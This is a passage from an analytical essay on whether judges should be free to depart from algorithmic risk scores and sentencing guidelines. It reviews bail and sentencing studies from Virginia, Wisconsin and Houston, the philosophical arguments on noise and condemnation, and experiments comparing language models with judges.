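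Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score. They compared people just below the cut-off for diversion with people just above it. The two groups are nearly alike in risk, so the recommendation is the most likely cause of any jump in sentences at the cut-off. In an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) capped sentences at 84 months so that a few very long ones could not distort the result. The gap was then 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

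The tool's recommendations affected judges' decisions at the cutoff, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion.

Virginia hoped to keep low-risk people out of prison without increasing crime. To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for offenders who were eligible for a score with how they changed for those who were not. Judges gave less prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, so the eligible group's overall use of jail and prison stayed about the same. If the scores had helped judges identify the more dangerous offenders, this shift should have reduced crime.

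Stevenson and Doleac did not detect a reduction in reoffending. Before the tool was introduced, about 19 percent of eligible offenders had a new felony conviction within three years. In the appendix, they estimate that the tool increased reoffending by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8. If the comparison group is fair, this leaves room for only a very small benefit. When they widened the study period from four years to six or eight, the estimated increase was about one point and was just statistically significant at the conventional level.

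In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac used the same cut-offs to estimate how imprisonment affects later offending, and found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This rules out the explanation that prison cancelled the benefit of locking up riskier people by making people more likely to offend later.

Weak predictions are a more plausible reason. The score's AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more facts about each offender, and it reached only 0.591. They think the figures are low partly because everyone in the sample had committed a fairly minor non-violent offence. Similar offenders are harder to rank by risk than a more varied group, such as one that includes both a 70-year-old leaving prison after four decades and a teenager on a drug charge.

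Judges' own aims also matter, since youth raises the risk score but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency. In the appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders with the same risk score, guideline recommendation and judge, and found that young offenders got sentences about 23 percent shorter than older ones. Matching on the recommendation is important because an older person with the same score as a 20-year-old probably has a worse record, and the recommendation reflects at least some of that record.

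In the same comparison, however, Black offenders got sentences about 12 percent longer than other offenders with the same score, recommendation and judge. Stevenson and Doleac added a second risk score that used race as a predictor, to test whether judges were reacting to a real difference in reoffending that the official score had missed, but the gap remained. Unrecorded facts might still explain some of it, but the result is a reason not to assume that departures correct the unfairness of a formula.

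The 2019 version found no evidence that the tool had widened racial disparities across the state. Disparities did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the recommendations, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

Virginia also had a separate tool for sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the recommended range, but the guidelines did not recommend a shorter sentence for a low score. Sentences were 34 percent longer just above the relevant cut-off, yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright proposed for Kentucky's bail judges. They could not confirm this, and judges might instead have concluded from the tool that sex offenders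 were less dangerous than they had thought.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. The 2019 version of their paper emphasized the harm to young people. As judges actually used it, the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. They also thought racial disparities might have grown slightly. The abstract of the 2024 version instead puts the reduction in incarceration first and lists longer sentences for young people as a drawback.

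The size of that benefit depends on details the recommendation leaves open, since diversion for somebody facing prison could mean no time in custody or a year in a local jail. In four alternative simulations in the appendix, incarceration ranged from 19 points lower to 5 points higher, although average sentences were shorter in all four. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also implies slightly more reoffending. A legislature might prefer that judges comply if it cared mostly about reducing imprisonment, but it would prefer their departures if it wanted leniency for the young.

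Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over the years, whereas people who worry about automation bias usually expect reliance to grow.

### Two obstacles to grading a departure

Stevenson and Doleac measured what happened when judges received a tool and used it as they liked. Their results do not identify which individual departures were mistakes, because that would require knowing what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation, which is often impossible.

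If a judge detains a defendant whom a tool recommended releasing before trial, the defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so researchers cannot check whether the judge's fear was justified. They call this the selective labels problem because they see outcomes only for the people judges chose to release.

Using released people to estimate how detained people with the same score would have behaved can understate the risk, because judges may detain people for reasons that the score does not include. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical scores, and the judge releases 70 and detains the other 30 because they threatened a witness. If 10 of the 70 get into trouble, this method assumes that about 4 of the 30 would have done so, but the true number might be 15. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the simulation of full compliance in Virginia relies on this method,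 which is a reason to treat its estimate of reoffending as tentative.

The other obstacle, known as the omitted payoff problem, is that a judge may be trying to achieve something that the tool does not measure. A judge who releases a high-risk mother of three may know that she is high-risk but think that her children's welfare matters more. Anyone who scores the decision as a forecast will mistake this deliberate choice for a prediction error.

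Both difficulties are easiest to reduce in bail cases. In some American courts, the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will flee or get into trouble, so a study has fewer legitimate aims to account for. Some courts also assign bail cases almost at random, to whichever judge is on duty. If a strict judge and a lenient judge receive similar defendants, the lenient judge's extra releases provide some evidence of how the people the strict judge detained would have behaved if released.

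Kleinberg and colleagues used both features in a 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The model could have cut the crime rate, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could have cut the number of people detained by up to 41.9 percent.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release dangerous people arrested for minor offenses. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from all levels of predicted risk, rather than just detaining the next most dangerous defendants.

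Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted and reached a more qualified result. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting an algorithm decide where these errors occurred was an improvement, but whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighs detention against crime.

### When bail judges override an algorithm

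These simulations compare an algorithm with judges who work alone. A judge who can see the algorithm's recommendation might do better than either, by following it in ordinary cases and departing from it when the algorithm has missed something. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges manage this.

The study covered 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A locally developed tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases, and release for the rest, usually with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

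An override rate of 18 percent does not by itself show heavy reliance on the tool, because much of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The tool recommended release in 84 percent of cases, and 83 percent of defendants were released. If the recommendations and decisions had been unrelated, they would have matched in about 72 percent of cases (0.84 × 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.17), compared with the 82 percent that did match.

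To see whether the overrides helped, one cannot just ask which judges' defendants behaved best. A judge who detains half of all defendants might have few failures simply because so few people are free to fail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In symbols, they calculated

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. The algorithm releases the same proportion of people as the judge, starting with the lowest scores.

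For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of them get into trouble, but only 11 would have if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge's departures raised the failure rate by 2 in 80, or 2.5 percentage points. A judge who is merely stricter than the tool's designers, and detains the people with the highest scores first, would get a Δ of zero. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

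The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, so the selective labels problem arises again. Angelova and colleagues addressed this using the near-random assignment of judges. They plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate among those released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody to estimate how often defendants would fail if all of them went free. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores.

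On average, the judges raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random. Judges could do worse than chance because the defendants they released were slightly worse risks than the whole group. The judges kept about a sixth of the defendants in jail, and 15.9 percent of those released failed. If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have failed.

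The 90 percent figure is much firmer than the 69 percent figure. The standard error on the 69 percent is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly range from about 40 percent to nearly all. The 90 percent has a standard error of 6 points and hardly moved when Angelova and colleagues changed the method of extrapolation or weighted each failure by its cost to society. They report the same figure in the journal version. The estimate depends on the near-random assignment of cases. Without using that, and assuming only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

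These judges also had little chance to do well, because much of what one person is supposed to notice about another was unavailable to them. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. A prosecutor was rarely present, and the defence gave only perfunctory information.

### What the better judges did differently

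About 10 percent of the judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge outperformed it. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to outperform the algorithm.

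The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm did not have. The written report listed some of these, such as whether the defendant had a telephone or lived in another state, and whether a court officer had noted a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges detained more people for having no telephone or an out-of-state address, though these facts predicted little. Those judges were also more willing to release people with a noted aggravating factor or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which predicted trouble.

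The weaker judges also reacted when they handled a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the defendants in those shifts had no connection to the case. The better judges' rates did not measurably change. The drop looks like an effect of the same fear of blame that may have made Kentucky's judges welcome a recommendation to release, although a vivid memory of the case could have the same effect.

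Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges on what mattered to them in setting money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. In practice, the better judges used money bail less and more often ordered supervision, treatment or no contact with the victim.

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify most of the good ones reliably, so the data don't allow a policy of giving discretion only to them. The "better" group in these comparisons includes every judge whom Angelova and colleagues could not confidently place below the algorithm. They did find that a judge's performance in the first half of the period helped to predict performance in the second half, so the differences are not just luck. Training judges to ignore telephone numbers and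 ask about money might be a more realistic use of the findings.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

A randomised trial avoids many of these statistical adjustments. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor pretrial score, before deciding on bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first field trial of its kind and report the analyses by Imai, Ben-Michael and their colleagues. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70 percent of the time, but they were no less likely than judges without it to be lenient with people who reoffended or harsh with people who would not have.

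The 70 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 82 percent rate in the mid-Atlantic city. If judges would have made the recommended decision in 65 percent of cases without the tool, the tool changed very little and probably had little effect on errors.

The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Suppose the researchers split the cases evenly and compared an outcome that occurs 30 percent of the time. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points, so a true improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, though a small improvement remains possible.

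Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the tool on its own and found that the tool did worse, as it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. This is nearly the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found, but both findings can be true because the studies examined different tools in different courts, and the Wisconsin decision was about the type and amount of bail. Whether an algorithm does better or worse than judges can vary from city to city, which is a good reason to test a tool in the court that plans to use it.

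The wider literature is also inconclusive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with somewhat less incarceration and slightly less reoffending, but the reviewers judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Taken together with the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their tool altogether, this evidence suggests that most tools have changed outcomes less than either their supporters or their critics expected.

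### Why the bail findings do not carry over to sentencing

The bail research does not necessarily mean that sentencing judges should depart less. Angelova and colleagues themselves warn that sentencing is different, because the law lets judges pursue several aims and a risk tool captures only some of them.

Suppose a judge sentences two men for the same burglary, a 19-year-old with a 40 percent risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old with a 30 percent risk. The judge sends the older man to prison because he planned the crime for weeks, and gives the younger man probation because he acted on a friend's dare. Judged only by predicted crime, the judge imprisoned the wrong man, but each may have received the sentence he deserved. Even if the 19-year-old reoffends, that doesn't show he deserved prison for the first burglary.

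Applying the calculation of Δ to sentencing would count every such decision against the judge. Virginia's judges would look like poor forecasters because they were lenient with the young, though many of them were probably lenient on principle. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research overstated judges' errors for this reason. They add that reluctance to jail teenagers may also affect bail decisions, even where the law allows judges to consider only risk.

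Missing outcomes are also a bigger problem at sentencing than at bail. A detained defendant's risk at bail concerns only the months until the case ends, whereas someone sentenced to 15 years cannot reoffend in the community until long after most studies end. Stevenson and Doleac left sex offenders out of their analysis of reoffending because so many were still in prison.

Part of the bail evidence does apply to sentencing. Judges at sentencing often depart because they think an offender is more or less dangerous than the score suggests, which is also a forecast. If a recent scandal or an out-of-state address misleads bail judges, there is no obvious reason why it would not mislead sentencing judges. Readers need to know why a judge departed before they can apply the research, because it gives good grounds to doubt departures based on a hunch about future crime, but none to doubt those based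 on blame, mercy or hardship to a family.

### Consistency among federal judges after 2005

Departures can also do harm even when no single departure is wrong. If one judge regularly gives 18 months and another 30 for the same robbery, each might defend the sentence, but the defendant's punishment depends on which judge hears the case. Critics of *Booker* feared that advisory guidelines would bring back this sort of disparity.

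Federal departure rates differ from place to place. In fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, judges sentenced inside the guideline range in 76.4 percent of cases in the Western District of Texas and 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California. Even within Georgia, the rate was 75.0 percent in the southern district and 35.1 percent in the northern.

These figures are poor evidence of disparity between judges, because districts hear different cases and their prosecutors have different habits. A border district full of immigration cases will have a high rate whichever judges sit there. The Commission's 2019 study of 30 cities provides better evidence because it compares judges within the same city. If a court assigns cases at random, its judges should receive roughly the same mix, so a lasting difference in their sentences probably comes from the judges themselves.

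Even then, some differences arise by chance. Suppose two equally severe judges each sentence 50 people, and the sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months. Each judge's average has a standard error of 1.7 months, so a gap of 2 or 3 months between them would be ordinary. A study that ignores this will find disparity even among equally severe judges, and more of it in courts where each judge hears fewer cases.

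Researchers also have to choose whether to measure each sentence's distance from its guideline range or its length in months. Suppose two people sold the same amount of heroin, but one persuaded the prosecutor to charge a smaller quantity and so has a lower range. If the judge sentences both at the bottom of their ranges, the first measure shows perfect consistency and the second shows a large gap. The first measure misses the effect of the prosecutor's decision, while the second can lead researchers to attribute that effect to the judge.

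The choice of years to compare also matters. *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in January 2005, but the Supreme Court did not make clear how much freedom this gave trial judges until *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, nearly three years later. Comparing 2004 with 2006 therefore tests a smaller change in the law than comparing 2004 with 2009. But by 2009 there were also new judges, new prosecution policies and different crimes, which could explain some of the difference in sentences.

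The average sentence could stay the same after *Booker* while differences between judges grew. If two judges both gave 24 months before the decision, and then gave 18 and 30 months after it, their average would be unchanged, but their sentences would differ by a year.

Judges' decisions can still vary considerably when they all receive the same advice. In the bail research by Angelova and colleagues, judges used the same tool and received broadly similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to more than 95 percent.

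## The arguments for and against freedom to depart

Judges who use the same tool release very different shares of their defendants, and some people conclude from this that judges have too much freedom. Others reply that a judge's job is to exercise judgment, and that people who do so will sometimes disagree. Defenders of this freedom give several separate reasons for it, and some justify much less freedom than others.

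### Cases the formula did not foresee

Aristotle gave the classic argument for letting judges depart from rules. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so a law that is right for most cases will be wrong for some. A judge should then decide those cases as the lawmaker would have done on seeing them. Aristotle called this correction equity. A guideline table or a sentencing model is general in the same way, because the people who made it did not know about the individual defendant.

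Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, responds to a modern version of the argument, which holds that every case is unique and no program could properly account for it. Thomsen replies that every case has endless properties, but most of them, such as the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, have no bearing on the sentence. The few that do can be identified with a theory of just sentencing and included in a program. Nobody can list every possible mitigating circumstance in advance, but the program can have a field where the judge records whether there are any. Thomsen adds that people are bad at weighing many factors at once, while a program does it easily.

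Thomsen is right that complexity alone is no obstacle to a program. But the extra field restores much of the judge's freedom. Suppose the program recommends three years for a man who turned himself in to protect a friend. If ticking the field always takes off six months, the program gives every unforeseen circumstance the same value, which is the kind of fault Aristotle had in mind. If the judge decides how much to take off, he or she is in effect departing from the recommendation. Thomsen accepts part of this, and expects any plausible program to need substantial involvement from judges.

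A formula can also fail because nobody entered a fact it would have used correctly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the bail files of Harris County, Texas. In one case, a man had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. In another, a man had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The court data recorded both as the same class of family assault. The first man was released on a promise to return to court, while the second had to put up money, and the stated reason for the difference was the severity of the violence.

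Recording injuries on the form would solve the problem for injuries, but not for facts that nobody thought to ask about. But a judge who is free to use unrecorded facts may use worthless ones, as the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did when they detained people for having no telephone. The argument from missing facts therefore supports departure when a judge can name a relevant fact that the formula lacked, but not when the judge would simply weigh the same facts differently.

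### Who condemns the offender

Some philosophers would object to automatic sentences even if they were as good as a judge's. *Justice by Algorithm*, an article on the moral limits of sentencing software, sets out the objection with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself. Judge Joe asks a program for a sentence and always imposes it. The program's sentences are exactly as good as Judy's, so any objection to Joe's method must rest on something other than the quality of his sentences.

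The article argues that Joe condemns nobody. It draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, because it expresses the community's disapproval. This matters to victims because it shows them that the community takes their rights seriously. The length of a sentence is part of the message. Robert Nozick wrote that punishment tells criminals "this is how wrong what you did was". When Joe gives one burglar four years and another two, he has not judged the first burglary to be worse. He can answer for his decision to rely on the program, but he cannot explain the difference between the two sentences as his own view.

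The article does not reserve sentencing decisions for judges, partly because it doubts that judges who see a recommendation will reliably think for themselves. Other people could do the condemning, provided they act for the political community. Officials who design a program to punish some crimes more severely than others are expressing a view about those crimes. A private company has no standing to do this unless public bodies effectively control what it builds. Machine learning raises a further problem, since no person wrote the rule that the computer follows. The article calls its requirement "meaningful public control", meaning that people with standing to act for the community must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions.

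The US federal guidelines meet this standard fairly well, because a public commission chose the figures and published its reasons. A vendor's secret formula fails it, and so does a chatbot. A model of past sentences falls in between, because judges passed all the sentences it was trained on, but none of them chose the rule it derived. The argument for keeping judges free to depart is therefore strong for commercial software and much weaker for an official table.

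The official table still reflects only the Sentencing Commission's judgment of how serious robbery is in general. The Commission never considered the particular robber being sentenced. If a sentence is meant to convey to him how wrong *his* act was, someone should have considered that act. The article suggests that onlookers can infer the degree of condemnation from the length of the sentence. That may satisfy onlookers, but it seems inadequate for the robber.

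Legal freedom to depart does not solve Joe's problem either, because he already has it and never uses it. Few real judges resemble him. In Malaysia's pilot, judges rejected the program's figure two times out of three. A judge who reads a recommendation, considers the case and agrees with the figure has decided the sentence herself, so the argument is not an objection to following advice as such.

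Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two American law professors, base their argument on democracy rather than condemnation. In their view, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, so that the roles could in principle be reversed. A program cannot meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it cannot be sent to prison. For judges, though, the reversal is mostly theoretical, because a federal judge in her sixties is very unlikely to be sentenced for selling crack. A jury drawn from the defendant's neighbourhood would fit the ideal better. The argument also bears more on who should judge than on how much discretion that person should have, since even a judge bound by a mandatory table could one day be a defendant.

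### Whether sentencing law could still change

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) contrasts "equitable justice", in which judges use discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures to facts. Because AI is efficient and at least appears impartial, Re and Solow-Niederman expect that over time it will encourage codified justice and change what lawyers and the public value in a court. People who grow used to uniform sentences may come to see an individualized one as a defect. Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that codified justice did not begin with AI, as a review on the website Jotwell points out.

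Their argument leads to a more specific worry that the law would stop developing if past sentences determined future ones. Suppose judges used to give 24 months for an offence but now think 12 is right. Every year, the court service retrains a model on the previous year's sentences, and the model recommends their average. If judges must follow the recommendation, it stays at 24 months. If they settle halfway between the recommendation and their own view, sentences fall to 18 months in the first year, 15 in the second and 13.5 in the third.

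If judges give the recommendation a weight of *w* and their own view the rest, the gap after *n* years is 12 × *w*ⁿ months. With a weight of nine-tenths, the gap takes seven years to halve. It would close more slowly still if the model were trained on several decades of cases. Sentences therefore change slowly when the recommendation heavily influences judges, and a ban on departures would stop them from changing at all.

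One reply is that somebody other than a judge can update the recommendation, as the US Sentencing Commission does most years. This works well for guideline tables but poorly for models that learn only from sentences. Even a commission needs some way to find out that a range is wrong. Frequent departures for the same stated reason are useful evidence, although they are evidence of what judges think, and judges' views can change for the worse.

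### Like cases and different judges

The main argument for restricting departures is that courts should treat like cases alike. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague gave in similar cases. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise". Noise does harm even when the average sentence is right, because one robber serving a year too little does not make up for another serving a year too long.

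Ryberg describes a mild remedy proposed by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, in which a model trained on past cases would show each judge how colleagues have been sentencing similar offenders. Judges could still depart, and Chiao would encourage them to do so in highly unusual cases. They would have to give reasons, and their sentences would go back into the data. He expects sentences to move closer to the average without anyone forcing judges to conform. The case for making sentences more uniform usually rests on proportionality, the principle that equally serious crimes deserve equally severe punishments.

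Ryberg accepts that sentences would become more alike but doubts that this would be an improvement. Many philosophers who believe in proportionality also think that courts punish far too severely. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. Suppose two robbers each deserve 12 months, but one judge would give 18 and another 30. If both judges instead follow a model's recommendation of 24, each robber serves 12 months too many, and the total excess is still 24 months. The robber who would have got 18 months serves six months more for the sake of consistency.

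Whether the change is neutral depends on how quickly over-punishment gets worse. *Noise* measures error by its square, which makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. On that measure, the two original sentences score 6² + 18² = 360 and the two uniform ones 12² + 12² = 288, so uniformity wins. This holds wherever the right sentence lies, because

average squared error = (average sentence − right sentence)² + variance,

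and reducing the variance always reduces the total if the average stays put.

Ryberg writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever defended the claim that each extra month in prison is worse than the one before, but Thomsen reports that many theories of just sentencing include something like it. The argument from noise depends on this claim whenever the average sentence is too high. It is not obvious whether the claim is true. A tenth extra year in prison may seem a graver injustice than the first extra month, but people often lose their jobs and homes in the first months, which suggests that the early part of a sentence does the most damage.

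Equality might also have some value of its own, apart from whether sentences are the right length. Ryberg tests this with a thief who wrongly gets 20 years for a minor theft. Hardly anyone would think it better to give the next thief 20 years too. Equality therefore can't always come first, and Ryberg knows of no theory that tells us how much equality to give up for sentences nearer the right length. But his example is extreme. When two sentences are both reasonable, a defendant has a fair complaint if he gets 30 months instead of 18 only because of which judge heard his case.

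Discretion can also conceal prejudice. A judge who is harsher towards one group may have an acceptable reason in each case, so the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. Stevenson and Doleac needed thousands of records to detect the racial gap in Virginia's sentences. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf argue that a carefully designed program could leave out every consideration that discriminates directly or indirectly. They also think sentencing suits computers because the court has already established the facts by that stage, so nobody has to decide whether a witness is telling the truth.

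That is often untrue in the United States, where judges may find further facts at sentencing, as the judge in Booker did. Bagaric and Wolf's account of recent history is also in tension with their proposal. They attribute much of the growth in American imprisonment to the sentencing grids that replaced a largely discretionary system. They hope a move to computers would prompt a broad rethinking of what sentences are for, but the rethinking that came with the move to grids made sentences harsher.

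Thomsen argues that a program written by hand from a sound theory of punishment would come closer to just sentences than judges do. But he fears that in practice, politicians who appeal to punitive voters would influence the program, and judges could no longer soften the results. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in principle but that perhaps we ought not to attempt it. This is a better defence of judicial freedom than many of its supporters have offered, though it only works where judges are more lenient than the rules. In the US federal courts they mostly are, since judges who sentence outside the guideline range without the prosecution's support usually go below it.

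### What magistrates in Houston do with their freedom

Both sides make assumptions about how judges decide when no formula binds them. Manchanda and colleagues tested some of these in their Harris County study of 22,361 bail decisions, which 21 magistrates made between 2020 and 2025 in the more serious misdemeanour cases that go to a hearing. The magistrates released 17.5 percent of defendants on a promise to return and required money from the rest.

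For each magistrate, the researchers searched for every short decision tree that fitted the record well. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an outstanding warrant. The researchers then set aside the decisions that none of a magistrate's well-fitting trees could predict, about 18 percent of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions on any branch reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

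The evidence here that magistrates don't give each defendant individual attention is weaker than it looks. Removing the cases that fit no tree necessarily makes the trees fit better, and before that step the best tree matched between about 60 and 99 percent of a magistrate's decisions, depending on the magistrate. A simple rule can also predict decisions that people considered carefully. For example, knowing whether the bone is broken would predict most doctors' decisions to put a leg in plaster, even if the doctors had examined every patient thoroughly.

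The researchers also read the files of 100 of the cases they had set aside. Every one involved a mistake on the form, an event outside the county that the data did not cover, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the database lacked, like the violence in the two family assaults. This supports the claim that judges often depart from their usual pattern because they know something that is not in the data. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had compared these files with a sample of ordinary ones. Most hearings probably produce some detail missing from the database, so finding one in an odd case does not prove that it changed the decision.

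To measure consistency, the researchers took a case, found a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate, and repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55 percent of the time.

The paper describes 55 percent agreement between magistrates as close to random guessing, which is doubtful. If two magistrates each refused release without payment at random in 82.5 percent of cases, they would agree 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The 55 percent figure must therefore be partly due to which cases were compared or to large differences in how often individual magistrates refused. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative but probably too wide, because the researchers had already removed the decisions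 that did not fit each magistrate's own pattern, which makes magistrates look more consistent with themselves.

Even with that allowance, the magistrates seem to follow different rules. Age was important in the models of all 21, yet the models for two of them gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. For 12 of the 21, the 15 most important factors included whether the defendant was African American. This does not establish discrimination, since race may stand in for facts missing from the data, but it gives a supervisor reason to examine those magistrates' decisions.

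The study therefore weakens the idealized view of discretion more than it supports the case for a formula. A single formula would remove the differences between magistrates, but somebody would first have to choose among 21 unofficial ones, and the data don't show which produced the best results.

### A language model that was indifferent to sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with human judges by giving it an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an imaginary appeal in an international war crimes case. It varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or went against it.

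Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning that it applied legal rules and disregarded the human story.

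Someone who wants to restrict discretion will say that legally irrelevant facts swayed the judges. But the students' results suggest that experience may have taught the judges when following a rule leads to a bad result, and most people would rather have an experienced judge than a student. Posner and Saran conclude that which of the two judged better may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have debated for centuries.

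The choice between these readings is somewhat easier at sentencing. A defendant's likeable character has little to do with whether a court convicted him correctly, so a judge who lets it affect an appeal has arguably made a mistake. At sentencing, the same information may bear on remorse, blame or the prospects of reform, and the law often requires the judge to consider it. A model that disregarded it would then be wrong. The experiment does not show that GPT-4o would do so, because there was no sentencing task, and newer models may behave differently anyway. The human results are also fairly fragile, because they come from 31 judges spread over four versions of a single case.

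The more recent *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) comes closer to the real task. It compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. That is an advantage if noise is the problem, but it doesn't show that the sentences were right, since a program that gave every offender five years would have no variation at all. To test accuracy, the study treated the judges' own average as the correct sentence.

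### The missing measure of a right sentence

The judges' average is a convenient benchmark, but a model that sentenced better than the judges would appear wrong when measured against it. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, argues that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of benchmark, because showing that a program sentences better than judges requires knowing which sentences are better. The natural standard is the best ethical theory of punishment, but philosophers disagree about which theory that is.

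Even agreement on a theory of punishment would not settle how long sentences should be, because most theories do not produce numbers. Retributivists hold that worse crimes deserve worse punishments, which ranks crimes but does not set the length of any sentence. Sentences of a week for theft and a year for murder fit that ranking, and so do sentences of ten years and fifty. Some philosophers have tried to set the scale by matching the worst crime with the worst punishment and the least serious crime with the mildest, but no version is generally accepted. Those who justify punishment by its effects would need to know how much crime each extra month of a sentence prevents, and nobody has measured that precisely enough.

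Ryberg points out that even an advisory program can't be evaluated without knowing which sentences are better. If a judge would have given eight months without the recommendation but gives six with it, we can't call the tool a success unless we know that six is better. A critic who faults a judge for ignoring a six-month recommendation and a defender who praises her for it also assume they know which sentence is better, but neither does.

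Ryberg accepts that some tools are plainly bad, such as one that gives everybody a life sentence. We can go further without a complete theory, because we can often recognise a bad reason for a sentence without knowing the right sentence. A departure is wrong if the judge made it because of the defendant's race or confused him with somebody else, and a recommendation is wrong if a clerk misread the form, as happened in Maryland. This lets us criticise many departures, but it can't settle a disagreement between two judges who both reasoned well.

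Thomsen suggests a way to act despite uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose we think there is a 45 percent chance that the right theory requires 30 days in prison, a 30 percent chance that it requires 180, and a 25 percent chance that it requires 135. Weighting each sentence by its probability gives about 101 days. Thomsen warns that this average assumes all the theories treat mistakes in the same way, and that the result may change a great deal if they don't, as it does with his figures.

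| How the cost of a mistake grows | Sentence with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| With the square of the distance from the right sentence | 101 days |
| In proportion to the distance | 135 days |
| In proportion, but a day too many costs twice as much as a day too few | 30 days |

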